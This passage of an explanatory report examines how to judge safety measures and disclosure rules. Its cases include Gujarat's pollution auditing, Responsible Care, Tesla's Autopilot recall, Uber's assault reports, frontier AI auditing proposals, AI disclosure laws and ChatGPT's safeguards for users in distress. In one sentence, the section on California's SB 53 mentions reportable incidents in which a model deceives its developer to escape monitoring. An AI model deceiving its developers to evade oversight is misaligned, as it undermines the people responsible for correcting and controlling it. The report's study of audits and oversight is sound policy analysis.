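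The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would do less if auditors still needed the plant's business next year. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, since auditors reported much more pollution when it began.

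The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, but these figures rely on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. They also warn that the effect might fade if auditors and back-checkers learned to collude.

In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment and penalties for falsified data, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

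### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

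*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined how the programme worked in its early years. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set out what companies should do, but not how much pollution they should cut.

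King and Lenox measured the programme's effect using the government's inventory of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies in the programme polluted more than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. Once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the programme may not have slowed improvement, but they found no sign that it helped.

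The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the years of the study, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But the companies that sped up their reductions were mostly outside the programme, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look more successful than it was.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using methods meant to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated in 2013 that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But their companion study found that it reduced accidents. They estimated about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants with one method and 0.7 fewer with another, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Members may have taken more care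 over accidents because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

### What happened when certification became compulsory

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's Terry Yosie responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying the association had modernised its system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to get certification from outside auditors. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King wrote that, according to a federal government report, the research had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

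A later study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

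The accident study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An earlier version, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), counted only 150 accidents in 16 years, 37% of them at members' facilities. Detecting a 30% fall takes about 150 accidents in the earlier period alone, by the rough formula for before-and-after comparisons. The researchers also suggest that certification had little to add because companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

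Certification auditors may also have checked the wrong thing. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, independent firms that meet the association's criteria do the audits, and an outside body oversees the firms. But they audit a company's management system, and a company can follow every procedure and still release as much pollution as before. In Gujarat, the auditors measured the pollution itself, and a second team checked their readings.

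Outside researchers had trouble getting even basic facts about the programme. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the association for membership records, but it refused, so they had to assume that companies listed as members in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

### When a regulator is watching

Companies sometimes keep their promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such a promise. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through.

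Those results are discouraging for safety features added after incidents, because companies often announce such features under threat of a lawsuit or new law, and after their record has started to look bad. But regulators don't choose at random which plants to monitor, so differences between the plants may explain part of the pattern.

Random inspections avoid that problem. California's workplace safety agency randomly picks some of the workplaces it inspects. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

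Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because the agency didn't choose these workplaces for a recent bad year. Some employers may have discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries after an inspection, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large fall in costs. Unlike Responsible Care's auditors, the inspectors worked for the state, had a legal right to enter and could issue fines.

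### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A regulator can also later check whether a safety measure worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA had spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the findings. The company still sent out a software update that added warnings and checks on drivers.

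In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes. That count alone is weak evidence about the update's effect, because the agency gave no rate to compare with the period before the recall.

NHTSA objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. The agency also tested cars before and after the update with the cabin camera obscured, and could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This was only one test condition, though one that Tesla had not chosen.

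NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%. This figure measures how many cars received the update, not whether it reduced crashes, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about that.

### Who evaluates AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do give testers more access, the contracts are rarely public, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

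Four kinds of evaluator were common in 2026. The table describes typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

| Evaluator | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts paid by the company | The company | The company | Whatever the company provides | Usually the company | The company decides |
| Outside testers without special access | The testers | Donors, universities or news outlets | The same as any user | The testers | Publicity, and sometimes an official investigation |
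| Testers with access under contract | The company and the testers, by agreement | The company or the testers' donors | Early or deeper access, within agreed limits | The contract decides | The company may change or delay a product |
| Government institutes | The government, though the company often has to agree | Taxpayers | Sometimes deep, but often voluntary | The government, which may withhold sensitive details | Mostly advice, unless a regulator acts on it |

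A finding can be right even if it has a weak position in the table. Clinicians paid by a company to rate its chatbot's answers may be excellent judges, but the company chose which answers they saw and can withhold a disappointing score. Reporters who test the same chatbot from ordinary accounts can publish whatever they find, but they can't count how many users it has failed. If both groups find an improvement, that is stronger evidence than either result alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

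Testers with access under contract can investigate things that ordinary users never see, as METR did when it examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026. But the company can usually decline to renew that access, so a tester that depends on it has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor, even if it takes no money from the company.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

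Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. They would examine a company's records, training processes and decisions as well as its models, and interview staff. The audits would cover risks such as users becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves, so they could examine the kind of safeguard that chatbot companies have added after teenagers' deaths.

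The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers, defined as those whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best. At the second level, auditors get more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the whole company. The researchers want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

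To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The researchers also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

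Developers could instead pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat, and an outside body could assign the auditors and hire a second team to repeat some of their tests. This would be harder to run for AI than for factories because there are only a few frontier developers and not many qualified auditors, and each auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets like that.

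Back-checks would also need adapting, because a developer may change its model between the audit and the repeat test. A different result would not prove that the auditor had been careless, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

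Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test or certify products. People who don't stand to gain should therefore check how much auditing is worth its cost.

### The companies' case for limits

Companies have reasonable grounds for refusing some requests. Chatbot conversations may contain medical details, confessions or other people's names, and users did not agree to let an auditor read them. But an evaluator often doesn't need to read them. To find out how often a distress alert misses a crisis, an auditor could write the analysis, watch the company run it and take away only the totals. Someone would still have to read a sample of conversations to check that the software had classified them correctly, but a small, vetted team could do that on the company's premises, with names removed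 from the conversations.

The security argument against deep access is that outsiders could leak a valuable model or reveal how to get around its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or redacted report, and the full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor has to trust the product it is auditing.

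Redaction creates a similar problem, since a company could call an embarrassing result a security risk. It would help to let the auditor or a regulator make the final decision about what to remove. Companies can fairly ask to correct factual errors before publication, as long as they can't change the conclusions.

The burden of an audit is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. An audit takes up engineers' time and may delay a release, including one that adds a safeguard people need. The proposal addresses this by demanding more of the companies closest to the frontier. A regulator could also let a company release an urgent safeguard first and require the audit within a few months, if the company keeps the records an auditor would need.

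## Judge what must be disclosed

A company can keep an honest audit private for years unless a contract or a law requires it to publish. Lawmakers often respond to a disaster by requiring companies to disclose more, because disclosure costs the government little and few people oppose it. But publishing a figure protects people only if someone reads it and responds in a way the company would rather avoid.

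That person may be a user who switches to a rival, an investor who sells shares, a regulator who opens an inquiry or a worker who demands safer conditions. Managers may also act first, to avoid embarrassment. It helps to judge a disclosure rule by which of these people will see the figures, whether they can understand them, and what they can do in response.

### Mine safety after Upper Big Branch

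On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress included a mine safety section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section covers mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these companies must include certain safety violations, fines, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice, known as an 8-K, when they receive certain serious orders, such as one warning of imminent danger.

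The federal mine safety agency already published these facts on its website. Because Congress had changed only where they appeared, researchers could measure the effect of showing them to investors.

In 2017, Hans Christensen and three co-authors used a difference-in-differences design to compare mines whose owners had to make the new Dodd-Frank safety disclosures with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the disclosures reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, and productivity fell by 0.9%.

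Mines report their own injuries, so some might have hidden a few. But government inspectors write the citations, and those fell by a similar proportion. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so the citations didn't fall just because inspectors spent less time at the mines.

The explosion itself is a more serious rival explanation. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. The comparison with other owners removes this effect only if both groups reacted equally to Upper Big Branch. Companies with public shareholders may have reacted more strongly, because another explosion would have hurt their share price whether or not they had to file anything. If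 so, part of the 13% would be due to the disaster rather than to disclosure.

The evidence suggests that the rule worked through investors. When a company reported a problem in an 8-K as well as on the agency's website, its share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the problem appeared only on the website, an extra loss of $28 million for a company worth $2 billion. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after an 8-K about imminent danger.

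Awuah-Offei (2020), in *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, found no significant share-price reaction to the disclosures in a mining company's periodic reports. The result is preliminary and covers only that company. Investors may react to a sudden alert but skip a table of violations near the back of an annual report.

Woody, a commentator on securities law, objects that the rule exempts every mine whose owner isn't registered with the SEC, and that it stretches the idea of what investors need to know. The exemption does limit the rule, since miners at private companies face the same gas and coal dust, but the owners have no public shareholders to worry about.

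### Press releases about workplace violations

Publicity can also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't name. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule for publicising serious violations. If an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press.

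An employer penalised $41,000 is probably much like one penalised $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. According to an earlier draft (Johnson, 2017), OSHA had told its staff about the cutoffs but not the public, so employers had no obvious reason to fight for a penalty just below a cutoff.

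After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reported that the effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, and that injuries and deaths also fell.

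The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions, but they need bargaining power to use it. Customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

Teenagers who use a chatbot have no union, so a rule that relies on publicity to make chatbots safer would have to get information to someone with more power over the company, such as a school district that buys its software or a regulator that can fine it.

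### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In principle, diners can respond to a disclosure more easily than almost anyone, because they can eat elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring San Francisco restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%. These figures measure purchase intentions rather than illness, and a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant might not have fallen ill there.

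For years, the best evidence that such disclosures prevent illness came from Los Angeles County, which began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998 and having the grades posted for customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and supporters of the grades often cited this result.

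Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reached a different conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect there because hospital admissions varied so much by chance. To find out why the Los Angeles result was so clear, they replaced the original five years of hospital data with records from 1983 to 2009. They also collected the reports of food-borne illnesses that doctors and laboratories must send to health departments.

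The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s. Its main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, and they also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not use them.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
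|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999, the rate fell by 41% in Los Angeles and 46% in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, where the outbreak had little effect. Their data also began in 1995, too late to show the full rise and fall.

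Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. They applied the original method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" there about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

The statistical model had a separate flaw. Jin and Leslie also compared food-related admissions with admissions for other digestive problems, such as ulcers, but their model assumed that the two would follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. Suppose food-related admissions fell by 20% in every county while ulcer admissions stayed level. Grades would have made no difference. But because the model has no separate trend for food-related illness, its estimate of the effect of grades would be the gap between food-related and ulcer admissions in Los Angeles, a 20% improvement. When Ho and colleagues allowed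 for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the south, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They still found a marked decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, which is possible, since restaurant chains often operate across county lines. But cases began falling years before the grades appeared, so this effect can't explain the early decline, though the outbreak can.

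The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that they did. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. Those findings are useful, but they concern steps that come before any reduction in illness. Inspection scores can also mislead. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found problems in how officials designed and ran the grading systems.

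### Heart surgeons and difficult patients

A company or professional can also improve a published figure by avoiding the cases most likely to worsen it. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 fairly healthy patients, of whom one dies, and 50 very ill patients, of whom five die. The published death rate is 4%. If the surgeon stops accepting the very ill patients, it falls to 1%. But if 10 of those 50 patients die without surgery, total deaths rise from six to 11.

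New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice warning signs that databases don't record. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. In the two states with report cards, illness among bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure. It did not fall among heart-attack patients as a whole, so the elderly population had not simply become healthier.

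To find out whether patients were better off, the researchers followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on couldn't affect who was counted. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, later readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. The effect on deaths was less certain, because deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another.

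The report cards did some good. Sicker heart-attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to help them. Other researchers found large improvements in New York's bypass surgery results, but many of those studies looked only at people who had the operation, so a shift toward healthier patients could explain part of the gain. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They could not determine whether hospitals later improved enough to reverse that.

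A chatbot company that had to publish the share of crisis conversations its model handled badly could similarly end difficult conversations early, or set its software to classify fewer conversations as crises. Its published failure rate would fall, and some of the people who most needed help would not be counted.

### Uber's safety reports

Few technology companies voluntarily publish counts of serious harm to their users. Uber began doing so in December 2019, after journalists investigated sexual assaults by its drivers. Its reports cover five categories in the United States: rape, attempted rape, unwanted touching of a sexual body part, unwanted kissing of a sexual body part, and unwanted kissing of a non-sexual body part. They include assaults on drivers as well as passengers. The largest category in 2018 was unwanted touching, with 1,560 reports, according to Fortune (2019).

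These figures are close to real outcome data, although many victims never report an assault. Uber also publishes its number of trips, so readers can calculate a rate. The federal auditor GAO found in 2024 that three ride-hailing companies use the same definitions for these five categories, which makes it possible to compare the companies.

The rate has fallen in each of Uber's reports. It was 16% lower in 2018 than in 2017, and over those two years Uber added features such as a button for calling the emergency services. KQED noted that the rate fell in all five categories that year. In its second report, on 2019 and 2020, Uber announced a 38% fall since the first. By 2022 the rate was 44% lower than in 2017, according to *Uber’s record on safety is clear* (2025) by Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas.

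None of this shows how much the safety features contributed. The pandemic cut demand for rides by as much as 80%, and Uber cautioned that the pandemic may have affected the assault figures (Fortune, 2022). Dividing by the number of trips adjusts for the drop in rides, but not for changes in the kinds of trips people took. Uber noted that people limited themselves to essential travel, so late-night trips home from bars may have made up a smaller share of rides.

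Uber received a report of sexual assault or misconduct almost every eight minutes on average between 2017 and 2022, according to court records that the New York Times used in August 2025 (The Star, *Uber faces growing pressure over sexual assault record*, 2026). That is about 400,000 reports. Uber's three safety reports counted only about 12,500 over the same six years, roughly 3% as many.

Nilles denied that Uber had hidden assaults. She said the vast majority of the 400,000 reports concerned less serious, non-physical behaviour, such as flirting, staring or commenting on someone's appearance. Uber had not put most of the reports through the checks it applies to its published figures, and some were false claims by people who wanted refunds. Uber sorts reports into 21 categories and publishes only the five most serious because, she said, staff can classify those more consistently. She also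 said Americans took 6.3 billion Uber trips in those years, so only about one trip in 16,000 led to a report.

This reasonably explains keeping the categories separate, since adding a rape to an unwelcome compliment would produce a meaningless total. But it doesn't justify leaving out 16 categories, which Uber could have published in a separate table with a warning about data quality. Some of them cover physical contact. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) reports that one company received 75,693 reports in its other categories in 2021 and 2022, including some of attempted kissing and touching.

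The less serious reports might also help to test safety features. If unwelcome sexual comments often come before assaults, they could serve as precursor events. Uber appears to use them this way. Nilles says that software which matches drivers with riders to reduce risk has lowered the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10%. She doesn't explain what Uber compared to get that figure, and outsiders don't have the data to check it.

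The companies also publish their figures late. GAO found that, as of June 2026, they had published no assault counts for 2023 to 2025. They had introduced three new safety features since 2024, so the public couldn't compare figures from before and after those changes. Three ride-hailing companies refused to give GAO unpublished data. GAO tried police records instead and found 424 assaults linked to ride-hailing or taxis in Los Angeles over three years, and 109 in Chicago. Police records leave out assaults that weren't reported to the police, so they can't replace the companies' counts.

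Even compulsory reporting may not inform the public. In California, Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, must report safety data to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The commission voted in August 2025 to release the data but had not done so ten months later (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). A San Francisco transport official was still asking for the figures in October (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

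### What AI laws require

Several new laws require AI companies to disclose safety information, but most cover policies or individual incident reports. The table describes the American laws as signed, the EU rules as originally adopted, and the audit proposal as announced in January 2026.

| Law or proposal | Start date | What the company must provide | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Its suicide-prevention protocol and a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Policies and one intermediate measure |
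| California SB 53, on frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and confidential reports of critical incidents | Mostly policies and test results, with some outcome data on rare disasters |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the companion is not human | Policies only |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 |
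| EU AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Reports of serious incidents to regulators | Outcome data on individual cases, but no public rates |
| Child-safety proposal from OpenAI and Common Sense Media | Proposed in January 2026 | Independent audits, reported to California's attorney general | Probably intermediate measures |

SB 243 comes closest to the kind of safeguard that companies added after teenagers' deaths. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the referral counts, but they will be hard to interpret. If a chatbot's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000 in a year, the software may have become better at detecting distress, the company may have twice as many users, or more users may be suicidal. The law does not require the company to report how many crises the software missed or whether the people it referred contacted a crisis service.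 Legislators removed a requirement from an earlier version of the bill that companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide themselves.

SB 53 addresses much larger disasters. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report some lesser events, including a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. They would not normally have to report a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

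Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information from these reports. The summary could help reveal new types of failure, but without figures for how much people use each model, it can't show whether a safeguard has made failures less frequent.

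In the EU, the definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so it could cover a suicide. But the link is hard to establish, because the company may never learn that a user has died. The Act has separate incident rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Most consumer chatbots fall outside that category. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

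OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, created the child-safety proposal in January 2026 by merging two competing California ballot measures. Independent audits could produce better evidence than a company's description of its own policies, depending on who chooses and pays the auditors. But checking whether parental controls work would still not show whether they reduce harm.

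### What a useful disclosure would contain

A regulator that wanted to know whether a safety feature reduces harm could require six things:

1. **Fixed definitions.** The company says exactly what counts as a harmful event, a crisis or a failure. If it changes a definition, it publishes the figures under both versions for at least a year.
2. **Denominators.** Every count comes with the number of users, conversations or trips behind it, separately for adults and minors.
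3. **Error rates.** The company reports how many real cases its software misses and how many of its alerts are false. People who don't work for the company check a random sample, including conversations the software did not flag.
4. **Adoption.** The company reports how many eligible people have the feature switched on, how many have turned it off, and how many act on its warnings.
5. **A limit on delay.** Figures appear within, say, three months of the period they cover. Serious incidents go to a regulator within days.
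6. **A repeat schedule.** The same figures appear every quarter, starting at least a year before a planned feature launches where possible, and the company can't skip a bad quarter.

A company whose chatbot alerts parents when a teenager is in distress might publish a quarterly disclosure like this one, which uses invented figures. Two million teenagers used the product, and 800,000 had a linked parent. The software sent 6,000 alerts, of which about 1,800 were false, and missed roughly as many real crises as it caught. Parents opened 3,500 alerts within an hour. The company learned of 12 serious injuries to teenage users, nine of them to teenagers without a linked parent.

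These figures still would not prove that the alerts prevented injuries, because families that link accounts may differ from those that don't. The 12 injuries are also only the ones the company heard about. A researcher allowed to match a sample of accounts to hospital records, without seeing names, could look for injuries it missed. A staggered rollout would allow a fairer comparison.

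## A worked assessment: ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress

No AI company appears to publish a quarterly disclosure like that one. To judge ChatGPT's safeguards, an outsider has to combine OpenAI's announcements and technical reports with tests run by others. The company made at least seven changes in the year after the Raine family sued.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
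| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls launch, with alerts about possible self-harm |
| 3 October 2025 | An updated GPT-5 model replaces ChatGPT's default model |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting which users are under 18 |
| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert |
| 14 May 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT can connect warning signs across separate conversations |
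| 13 July 2026 | Parent alerts expand to cover teenagers banned for violent activity |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens launches, with stronger default protections |
| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general announce suits against OpenAI |

A suit filed in 2026 may concern conversations from before the safeguards existed, so a rise in lawsuits doesn't show that the safeguards failed. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a California court had combined a number of mental-health cases into one proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement until the facts had come out in court.

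### What each safeguard acts on

If the Raine complaint is right, at least three things contributed to Adam Raine's death: ChatGPT gave dangerous answers, the conversations went on for months, and the chatbot had no way to alert his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Axios reported a week after the suit that ChatGPT already sent users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines. Adding more referrals alone would not have addressed the alleged causes. The October model update addresses those causes better because it changes ChatGPT's answers and works without anyone switching it on. It also covers signs of psychosis and mania, which are relevant to one of the cases Axios described, in which a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

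The parental alerts tell parents when a teenager may be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, software checks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar system for adults. The user names a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. ChatGPT warns the user before it notifies the contact, and the message leaves out what the user wrote. Like the parental alerts, this system ranks low in the hierarchy of controls.

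ChatGPT for Teens ranks higher. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users enter it automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. It restricts content on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and the chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI wants it to be safe even for families that don't use parental controls, according to Fortune (2026). It reminds teenagers to take breaks, but they can still carry on open-ended conversations, which Character.AI banned for users it knew to be minors.

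### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published its most detailed evidence on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer pointed out that this is about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

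This figure is an estimate of how many users were in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people in distress would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot. Such rare cases are also hard to measure. A detector that caught all 1.2 million people but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would add about 800,000 false cases, or 40% of the people it flagged. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its numbers considerably.

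OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's answers about suicide and self-harm had improved. The table adds two results from *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report the company released the same day. The percentage decreases in the last three rows are calculated from the scores.

| Result for self-harm and suicide | Compared with | Sample | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's standards | GPT-5 as of 15 August | Live conversations | OpenAI's own estimate |
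| 52% fewer undesired answers | GPT-4o, an older model | 630 answers in difficult conversations | Clinicians |
| Compliance up from 77% to 91%, or 61% fewer failures | The previous GPT-5 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Software |
| Test on suicidal intent: 87.4% to 93.3%, or 47% fewer failures | GPT-5 as of 15 August | Difficult test cases | Software |
| Test on self-harm instructions: 80.5% to 89.0%, or 44% fewer failures | GPT-5 as of 15 August | Difficult test cases | Software |

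These results all point in the same direction, but they don't measure the same thing. On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed another 65%, the total improvement on GPT-4o should have been about 74%:

1 − (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74

The clinicians found 52%. They may have seen harder conversations, or they may have been stricter than OpenAI's software.

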